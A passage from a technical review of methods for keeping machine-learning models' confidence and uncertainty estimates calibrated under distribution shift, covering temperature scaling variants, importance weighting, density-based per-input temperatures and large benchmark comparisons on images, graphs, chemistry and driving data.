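| Ensemble of five networks | 96% | 91% | 60% | 0.41 |
| Boosted trees with Gaussian output | 88% | 81% | 40% | 0.15 |

Lawal and colleagues didn't test the NLL-fitted $s$, but the conformal factor on the Gaussian process is very similar, since it also multiplies each predicted standard deviation by one number computed from held-out data. Its coverage averages 75% but varies widely, with 100% on concrete and 32% on the resistance of yacht hulls. Much of its advantage comes from very wide intervals.

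They also measured the rank correlation between improvements on validation data and improvements on test data, which was 0.33 without a shift, 0.40 under the mild shift and 0.04 under the severe one. The Gaussian process's kernel, which determines how fast uncertainty grows away from the data, had especially erratic effects. Choosing it by validation score raised the coverage of the conformal version from 25% to 72% on a building-energy dataset and lowered it from 100% to 54% on a ship-engine dataset. The ambiguity between 4 and 28 therefore also appears on real data, where settings that look similar on familiar inputs imply very different uncertainty elsewhere.

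The ensemble's intervals were too narrow, but they were wider where its errors were larger, with a median rank correlation of 0.65. Scaling them by a factor fitted to labels from the new data might therefore restore coverage. This would help the tree-based methods less, because their interval widths had little relation to their errors. On the building data, the trees kept predicting the heating load they had learned for the most heavily glazed buildings in the training set, and their intervals covered about 2% of the true values.

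The choice of calibration examples matters even without a shift. The engine data contain many readings per engine. When Lawal and colleagues calibrated on readings from engines that the model had also trained on, the coverage of one conformal method on new engines fell from 96% to 90%, and from 90% to 78% in the worst group. The model's errors on the calibration readings were too small because it had already trained on data from the same engines.

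### Robots and chemistry

If the shift changes only the mix of inputs and the old data still include examples like the new ones, reweighting the calibration examples can restore coverage. In a test on robot movements, *Calibrated for Which Policy?* (2026) found that the coverage of nominal 90% intervals fell from 90.2% to 81.6%, 69.0% and 55.0% as the shift grew. Weighting each calibration example by how much more common examples like it had become brought coverage back to about 91% but widened the intervals. Lawal and colleagues tried a similar method, which gives no interval when too few calibration examples resemble the new input. Under severe shift, it gave no interval 85% of the time.

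In chemistry, the ranking of predicted errors sometimes carries over to unfamiliar data better than their scale. Schmid, Setzer and Scheurer (2026), in *Towards Out-of-Distribution Uncertainty Quantification for Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials via Pre-Training*, studied networks that predict the energy of an arrangement of atoms, and used a conformal factor to scale the predicted errors. Their miscalibration score, which runs from 0 to 0.5, was between 0.005 and 0.105 on familiar kinds of material but averaged more than 0.35 for some models on the energies of molecules that stick to surfaces. The rank correlation between predicted and actual error reached 0.76 on one set of surface reactions but was negative on others.

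More encouragingly, *A prediction rigidity formalism for low-cost uncertainties in trained neural networks* (2024) reports good uncertainty estimates even on out-of-distribution inputs, using a last-layer method closely related to the Laplace approximation. A few new labels may also help considerably. *Flexible Uncertainty Calibration for Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials* (2025) found that a more flexible correction stabilised after about 50 calibration configurations on a dataset of molecules very different from the training data. By the formula above, 50 independent Gaussian errors determine a single factor to within about 10%.

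## Ways of choosing the temperature when a shift is expected

A practitioner with a few hundred labelled examples from the new data can fit a new temperature to them. Without such labels, researchers have tried using validation data that imitate a shift or help prepare for one, unlabelled inputs from the new data, and a measure of how unusual each input is.

### Adding noise to the validation images

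Tomani, Gruber and colleagues (2020), in *Post-hoc Uncertainty Calibration for Domain Drift Scenarios*, keep the usual NLL criterion and change the images:

1. Find ten levels of Gaussian noise at which the network's accuracy falls in equal steps from its normal value to chance.
2. Add noise to each validation image at one of these levels, picked at random.
3. Fit $T$ to the noisy images and their original labels.

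The resulting temperature is a compromise between mild and severe shifts. The method relies on the network's logits responding to noise much as they will to the real shift.

They tested the method on CIFAR-10 images that they had rotated, sheared or zoomed, and on ImageNet images with standard distortions. Compared with an ordinary temperature, one fitted to noisy images lowered the average ECE from 16% to 9% over four CIFAR-10 networks and from 7.5% to 6.2% over seven ImageNet networks. It did not help every ImageNet network, and the ECE of a VGG19 rose from 4.5% to 9.3%. For a MobileNetV2, an ordinary temperature raised the ECE from 6.3% to 14.3%, while one fitted to noisy images raised it to 9.9%.

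The method also makes the model less confident when no shift occurs. Zou and colleagues tried it with a more flexible correction, a smooth curve fitted to the confidences. For a ResNet-152, the noise cut the ECE on ImageNet-Sketch, a set of black-and-white drawings of the ImageNet classes, from 19.6% to 8.0%. On the easiest version of ImageNet-V2, a newer set of photographs of the same classes, the noise raised the ECE from 1.3% to 9.3%.

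### Adding unrelated images

Roschewitz and colleagues tested a change that leaves the validation images alone:

1. Collect images that have nothing to do with the task, about a tenth as many as there are validation images.
2. Label each one with a probability of $1/K$ for every class.
3. Fit $T$ to the combined set.

They used photographs of textures for every task, even for mammograms. The outlier term for tuning $\lambda$ is based on a similar idea.

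The slope of the NLL shows what these images do. An unrelated image with logits $z_k$ adds a term proportional to

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k(b)\,z_k - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} z_k,$$

where $b = 1/T$. The softmax gives larger probabilities to larger logits, so this term is never negative, and unrelated images can never lower the fitted temperature. Take the earlier two-class model with log-odds of 4 on every input and 90% accuracy, whose best temperature is 1.82. Suppose it also has log-odds of 4 on the unrelated images. Each of them counts as half right, so the apparent accuracy drops to 86.4% and the temperature rises to 2.17. The model is now 3.6 points underconfident on familiar data, and it would be calibrated after a shift that lowered its accuracy by 3.6 points.

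The unrelated images contain no information about the coming shift. They add a safety margin to the temperature, and the size of that margin depends on how confident the network is about textures.

### Using several labelled sources

Some practitioners have labelled data from several hospitals or laboratories and expect to use the model at a new one. Yu, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling*, make use of the differences between the sources:

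1. Fit a separate temperature for each source.
2. Attach that temperature to every validation example from the source, along with the features that enter the network's final layer.
3. Fit a linear regression that predicts the temperature from the features.
4. For a new input, predict a temperature and divide the logits by it.

The method assumes that the new source resembles one of the known sources or a mixture of them. If the new source's features are far from the known ones, the regression could predict an absurd temperature, even a negative one.

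Predicting the temperature worked very well on microscope images of cells from different experiments. Yu and colleagues calibrated a ResNet-50 on four experiments and tested it on 14 others. The average ECE was 26.2% without scaling, 13.8% with one temperature for the pooled data, and 5.3% with predicted temperatures. The predicted temperatures helped less on photographs, reducing the ECE from 5.7% to 4.6% on distorted ImageNet images and from 10.8% to 9.8% on landmarks.

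The method helps much less when the new source looks very different from the earlier ones. New batches of cell images look much like old ones, but a new visual style can be hard to predict from other styles. Choi, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency-Guided Temperature Scaling Using Style and Content Information for Out-of-Domain Calibration*, tested the method on PACS, which shows the same seven classes in photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. They trained and calibrated on three styles and tested on the fourth. Predicted temperatures gave an average ECE of 9.5%, slightly worse than the 9.1% from an ordinary temperature.

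### Swapping styles

Choi and colleagues propose a different use of the same data. In an image network, the mean and standard deviation of each channel in an early layer capture much of the picture's style, and what remains after normalising the channel captures its content. Their method is:

1. Take two validation images of the same class.
2. Inside the network, combine the first image's content with the second's style, and compute the class probabilities $p_{\text{style}}$.
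3. Combine the first image's style with the second's content to get $p_{\text{content}}$.
4. Choose the $T$ that minimises the average of

$$-\log p_T(y) + \lambda_1 D(p_T \,\|\, p_{\text{style}}) + \lambda_2 D(p_T \,\|\, p_{\text{content}}),$$

where $p_T$ is the scaled prediction for the first image, $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are weights chosen for each dataset (unrelated to the prior precision).

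The temperature scales only the original prediction. If a new style lowers the network's confidence or changes its answer, a higher temperature brings the original prediction closer to the one made under the new style. The method therefore assumes that swapping among the known styles affects the network's predictions about as much as the new style will.

The table gives the ECE averaged over all choices of the unseen source. Digits-DG has handwritten and printed digits from four sources, and VLCS has photographs from four collections.

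| Dataset | No scaling | Ordinary temperature | Noisy images | Predicted from sources | Style and content | Oracle temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 9.8% | 9.1% | 9.2% | 9.5% | 4.3% | 3.6% |
| Office-Home | 10.5% | 9.8% | 6.0% | 10.3% | 4.8% | 3.1% |
| Digits-DG | 12.6% | 11.1% | 7.3% | 10.9% | 6.5% | 4.7% |
| VLCS | 16.9% | 14.0% | 15.1% | 13.1% | 12.9% | 8.7% |

Style swapping did better than an ordinary temperature on 13 of the 16 unseen sources. On the other three, the ordinary temperature already worked well. On the PACS photographs, for example, style swapping raised the ECE from 1.0% to 8.6%, and noisy validation images raised it to 15.7%. The network had started from weights trained on ImageNet photographs, so photographs were easy for it. A temperature chosen for harder data makes calibration worse if the new data turn out to be easy.

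Much of the gain doesn't depend on swapping styles. A simpler version, which only makes the predictions for two images of the same class more similar, had an ECE of 5.3% on Office-Home and 7.0% on Digits-DG.

### Reweighting the validation data

Unlabelled inputs from the new data show which kinds of input have become more common. Let $p(x)$ be the density of the old inputs and $q(x)$ that of the new ones. Under covariate shift, the expected loss on the new data is a weighted average over the old data:

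$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\bigl[\ell_T(x, y)\bigr] = \mathbb{E}_{p}\bigl[w(x)\,\ell_T(x, y)\bigr], \qquad w(x) = \frac{q(x)}{p(x)}$$

This is importance weighting. The steps are:

1. Train a classifier to distinguish new inputs from old ones, using equal numbers of each.
2. Give each validation example the weight $w(x) = P(\text{new} \mid x)/P(\text{old} \mid x)$.
3. Choose the $T$ that minimises the weighted loss.

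The earlier model needs no correction on inputs with log-odds of 2 but is overconfident on those with log-odds of 6. The validation set has equal numbers of each, and its best temperature is 2.03. If 90% of the new inputs have log-odds of 2, the weights are $0.9/0.5 = 1.8$ for those inputs and $0.1/0.5 = 0.2$ for the rest, and the weighted fit gives the correct new temperature, 1.16.

In *Calibrated Prediction with Covariate Shift via Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, Park and colleagues (2020) use the Brier score as the loss. In *Transferable Calibration with Lower Bias and Variance in Domain Adaptation*, Wang, Long and colleagues (2020) propose TransCal, which uses the ECE with extra terms to reduce the effect of errors in the weights. They accept that the ECE is not a proper score, but argue that this matters less here because a temperature can't change the accuracy. *Unsupervised Calibration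 under Covariate Shift* (2020) applies the same weighting to Platt scaling as well.

Importance weighting needs the validation inputs and the new inputs to overlap. Suppose a kind of input makes up 1% of the validation data and 99% of the new data. In a validation set of 1,000, its ten examples each have a weight of 99, and the fit depends almost entirely on them. If that kind of input never occurs in the validation data, weighting cannot make up for its absence. Wang and colleagues assume that no weight exceeds a limit $M$, and their bound on the squared error of the weights grows with $(M+1)^4$. Raising $M$ from 2 to 20 makes the bound about 2,400 times larger.

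Park and colleagues try to create overlap by training the network so that a classifier can't tell old features from new ones. They call this a heuristic. Johansson and colleagues showed with their formula that making the features look alike doesn't ensure that the labels depend on them in the same way.

### Matching on average confidence

Salvador, Voleti and colleagues (2021), in *Frustratingly Easy Uncertainty Estimation for Distribution Shift*, avoid estimating densities. They look for a labelled dataset on which the network is about as confident as it is on the new data:

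1. Pixelate the validation images at five strengths. With the originals, this makes six labelled sets.
2. For each set, fit a temperature and record the network's average confidence before scaling.
3. Compute the average confidence on the new, unlabelled images.
4. Use the temperature from the set with the closest average.

A sample of 100 new images is enough for step 3. The paper also tests a version without steps 3 and 4, which fits one temperature to all six sets together and needs no images from the new data.

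Matching assumes that two datasets with the same average confidence need the same temperature, which can be badly wrong. If a two-class model has log-odds of 4 on every pixelated image and every foggy one, but is right on 90% of the pixelated images and 70% of the foggy ones, matching gives a temperature of 1.82 for the foggy images when the best temperature is 4.72.

Salvador and colleagues compared both versions with importance weighting. The ImageNet network had seen only the original photographs. For Office-Home and VisDA (computer-rendered objects in training, real photographs in use), they trained the networks with domain adaptation, which uses unlabelled images from the new data to raise accuracy there. These are the ECEs, averaged over 12 pairs of styles for Office-Home and six adaptation methods for VisDA:

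| Correction | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-Sketch | Office-Home | VisDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.8% | 22.3% | 14.0% | 22.8% |
| Ordinary temperature | 4.8% | 16.1% | 13.9% | 23.0% |
| Weighting, Park and colleagues | 5.3% | 38.8% | 13.9% | 22.3% |
| Weighting, Wang and colleagues | 12.3% | 52.2% | 11.3% | 27.2% |
| Pixelated images, all together | 4.7% | 15.9% | 12.5% | 14.1% |
| Pixelated images, matched | 4.4% | 10.7% | 14.3% | 17.2% |

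Importance weighting did worst on ImageNet-Sketch, where the old and new images hardly overlap, so the weights were poor. It was far worse there than no correction. TransCal was the best method on Office-Home, where domain adaptation had made the features of the two styles more alike. But it was the worst on VisDA, where the networks also had domain adaptation.

Matching did best on the two ImageNet tests but slightly worse than an ordinary temperature on Office-Home. For four of the 12 pairs of styles, it gave the same ECE as the ordinary temperature, so it had presumably chosen the unaltered validation set. In one of the four, from paintings to clip art, the ECE was 28%. The network must have been about as confident on the clip art as on the paintings, but much less accurate. Wang and colleagues observed a related problem on Office-Home, where domain adaptation raised accuracy on the new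 data but worsened the ECE.

Zou and colleagues also use average confidence, but to blend two corrections. They fit one temperature, $T_{\text{easy}}$, to the whole validation set. For the other, $T_{\text{hard}}$, they discard right predictions until there are ten wrong ones for each that remains. For a new dataset, the blended temperature satisfies

$$\frac{1}{T} = \frac{\alpha}{T_{\text{easy}}} + \frac{1-\alpha}{T_{\text{hard}}}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\text{average confidence on the new data}}{\text{average confidence on the validation data}}$$

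If $T_{\text{easy}} = 1.25$, $T_{\text{hard}} = 5$ and average confidence drops from 80% to 60%, then $\alpha$ is 0.75 and the blended temperature is 1.54. If confidence doesn't drop, $\alpha$ is 1 and the ordinary temperature applies, so the method does almost no harm on familiar data.

For a ResNet-152, blending lowered the ECE from 15.8% to 10.4% on ImageNet-Sketch and from 10.5% to 6.7% on a set of artistic renditions. It lowered the ECE only from 42.6% to 38.1% on photographs that researchers had selected because a similar network misclassified them. Average confidence falls too little on such images to show how many predictions are wrong.

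### Estimating the new accuracy

Bahi puts the difficulty in its barest form. Someone who knew the accuracy on the new data could choose the $T$ that makes the average confidence equal to it. In Bahi's theory of graph networks, where one factor $k$ describes the whole shift, this single number is all that the correction requires. The method, STAC, estimates it without labels:

1. Before the shift, set a confidence threshold so that the share of nodes above it equals the accuracy. After the shift, the share above the same threshold is one estimate of the new accuracy.
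2. Change the graph's features and links slightly, six to ten times, and measure how often the predictions agree. This is a second estimate.
3. Take the lower of the two.
4. Choose the $T$ at which the average confidence equals it.

On simulated graphs whose features had become noisier, STAC reduced the ECE to 10.0%, compared with 19.1% for the old temperature and 2.4% for the oracle. On all five real graphs, STAC gave a higher ECE than no scaling: 20.0% on roman-empire, 43.2% on amazon-ratings, 16.8% on tolokers, 12.8% on minesweeper and 2.8% on questions. A single oracle temperature had brought the ECE to 2.4% or less on every graph.

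The fault lay in the accuracy estimate, which was 81% on amazon-ratings when the true accuracy was 38%. By the earlier lower bound on calibration error, matching the average confidence to an estimate 43 points too high guaranteed an ECE of at least about 43%. Agreement between repeated predictions is a weak guide to accuracy because a network can make the same mistake every time. Bahi reports this as a negative result and names estimating accuracy without labels as the main unsolved problem for calibration under shift on graphs.

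### A temperature for each input

Methods that adjust one temperature for a whole dataset need the new inputs to arrive as a group. If familiar and unfamiliar inputs come mixed together, a temperature that depends on the input could suit both. Researchers usually base it on how unusual the input's features are. (The predictors for language models, such as Thermometer, rely on prompt features in a similar way.)

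Joy, Pinto and colleagues (2022), in *Sample-dependent Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Improved Calibration*, do this in three steps:

1. Train a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses data into a few numbers, on the classifier's features for held-out images, so that each class forms a Gaussian cluster.
2. For each input, compute its log-density under every cluster.
3. Use a small second network to turn these values into a temperature, trained to minimise the NLL.

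The second network, like an ordinary temperature, must be fitted on held-out images, because on the training images it would learn to be confident everywhere. On CIFAR-10, most mistakes lay far from the cluster centres, so the density is useful for identifying them. Joy and colleagues report a lower ECE both on ordinary test images and under covariate shift, with training times mostly under a minute.

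Density-aware calibration (DAC), from *Beyond In-Domain Scenarios* (2023), adjusts the temperature for each input according to how far the input lies from its nearest neighbours among known examples, measured at several layers of the network. It can be added to other corrections. Adding it to temperature scaling lowered the loss for nine of 12 image classifiers, by 4% for a VGG16 on CIFAR-100 and by at most 1.2% for the other eight.

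*Query2Uncertainty* brings the idea to detectors that find objects in three dimensions for self-driving cars. For each candidate object, it estimates how common the object's features were among correctly detected training objects. Let $d(x)$ be the log of this density, standardised so that it averages zero on the calibration data. The temperature is

$$T(x) = T\,\bigl[1 + \gamma \tanh\bigl(s\,d(x)\bigr)\bigr],$$

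which always stays between $(1-\gamma)T$ and $(1+\gamma)T$, however strange the object. Minimising the NLL on unshifted data determines both $T$ and the sensitivity $s$. The method thus learns how errors vary with density among familiar objects and assumes that the same pattern continues among unfamiliar ones.

The detectors also predict a variance for each object's position and size. The method rescales this variance, adds a constant, and multiplies the result by a bracketed factor of the same form, with its own sensitivity. The criterion for this fit is the average gap between nominal and actual coverage over all interval levels.

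The test used a camera detector and a LiDAR (laser ranging) detector, with simulated distortions of the sensor data at three strengths. The table compares corrections with and without the density term. The error for confidence is an ECE that compares confidence with the share of detections that match a real object, and the error for variances is the average coverage gap.

| Correction | Camera, without | Camera, with | LiDAR, without | LiDAR, with |
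|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence, temperature | 10.3% | 9.7% | 13.4% | 13.0% |
| Confidence, isotonic regression | 7.4% | 7.2% | 7.1% | 6.9% |
| Variance of position | 3.8% | 3.5% | 5.3% | 4.0% |
| Variance of size | 4.2% | 4.2% | 5.1% | 3.9% |

The density term helped in every row, most of all with the LiDAR variances, where it cut the error by about 23%. For confidence, the choice of correction mattered more than the density term. Isotonic regression without the term was much better calibrated than a temperature with it. Results were similar after training and calibration in Boston and testing in Singapore, where the density term lowered the confidence error from 8.5% to 8.0% with a temperature and from 5.1% to 3.6% with isotonic regression. On undistorted data, the term raised the camera detector's error with a temperature from 5.3% to 5.8%.

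### The largest test on natural shifts

Most of these methods did well in the papers that introduced them, often on simulated distortions. Roschewitz and colleagues tested several of them independently on natural shifts, in eight tasks:

| Task | Familiar data | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Disease in chest X-rays | One collection (CheXpert) | Another (MIMIC-CXR) |
| Grade of diabetic eye disease | One collection | Two from other countries, with different equipment |
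| Breast density in mammograms | One type of scanner | Other scanners and image types |
| Tumours in tissue | Three hospitals | Two other hospitals |
| Animals in camera traps | Some locations | Other locations |
| Living things, 17 classes | Some subtypes of each class | Other subtypes |
| Mixed categories, 30 classes | Some subtypes of each class | Other subtypes |
| Objects, 345 classes | Photographs | Clip art, infographics, paintings, drawings and sketches |

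The study compared ten corrections applied after training on 420 models, using the ECE and the Brier score. Six architectures started from random weights, and four or five versions per task started from foundation models. Each combination was trained with five losses.

Roschewitz and colleagues started from a 2024 method by Kim and Kwon that had achieved the best results on distorted CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images. It sets a temperature for each input from the log of the sum of its exponentiated logits, and it also uses a small set of unrelated images during calibration. They suspected that these images gave the method an unfair advantage, so they gave the same images to the simpler methods.

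The advantage disappeared. On shifted data, corrections fitted with unrelated images differed significantly from those fitted without them and were better calibrated in all eight tasks. The corrections that used these images did not differ significantly from one another. Ordinary temperature scaling with unrelated images was the most consistent choice and did at least as well as Kim and Kwon's method. Adding DAC helped considerably on mammograms, made some corrections worse on tissue images, and changed little on chest X-rays and the two tasks with new subtypes.

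The most reliable method in this comparison used a single temperature that doesn't adapt to the shift. It was somewhat higher than the validation data alone would give, since unrelated images can only raise the fitted temperature. More complex methods have to detect a shift and judge its size, and the result suggests that errors in doing so often cancel the benefit.

The higher temperature can worsen calibration on familiar data. In five of the eight tasks, there was a trade-off between calibration on shifted data and on familiar data, and the corrections with unrelated images sometimes had a much higher ECE on familiar data. The best number of unrelated images also varied between tasks. Roschewitz and colleagues chose a number equal to a tenth of the validation set after looking at results on both familiar and shifted data, so the method may do slightly less well on an untested shift.

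Changes to training also helped, but mainly when the models were not corrected afterwards. Label smoothing moves a little of the target probability from the true class to the others, and entropy regularisation rewards less confident predictions. Models trained with both had the lowest uncorrected ECE on shifted data in seven of the eight tasks, and half the ECE of ordinarily trained models in the two tasks with new subtypes. When a correction was fitted after training, the choice of loss made no consistent difference.

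Models that started from foundation models were better calibrated under shift whichever correction was used, and a separate test indicated that this was due to their pretraining rather than their size. Unrelated images still helped these models. When those images were used, temperature scaling gave the best calibration, averaged over familiar and shifted data, in six of the eight tasks.

### Temperatures for ensembles

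The advice changes for ensembles. In all eight tasks that Roschewitz and colleagues tested with ensembles of three models, temperature-scaling each member before averaging worked better on shifted data than scaling the average. On in-distribution data, scaling the average gave a lower expected calibration error in five of the eight tasks.

A likely reason is that averaging lowers confidence, so the average of calibrated members is somewhat underconfident on familiar data. A temperature fitted to the average corrects this by sharpening the predictions, but it also sharpens them on shifted data, where the lower confidence would have been useful.

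Adding unrelated images to the validation data helped single models but often made ensembles worse calibrated. For eye images, mammograms and tissue images, it raised the ensembles' ECE under shift and did even more harm on familiar data. Averaging the members' predictions had probably already reduced overconfidence enough. Ensembles of fine-tuned foundation models had the best calibration on both familiar and shifted data when each member's temperature was fitted separately on validation data without unrelated images.
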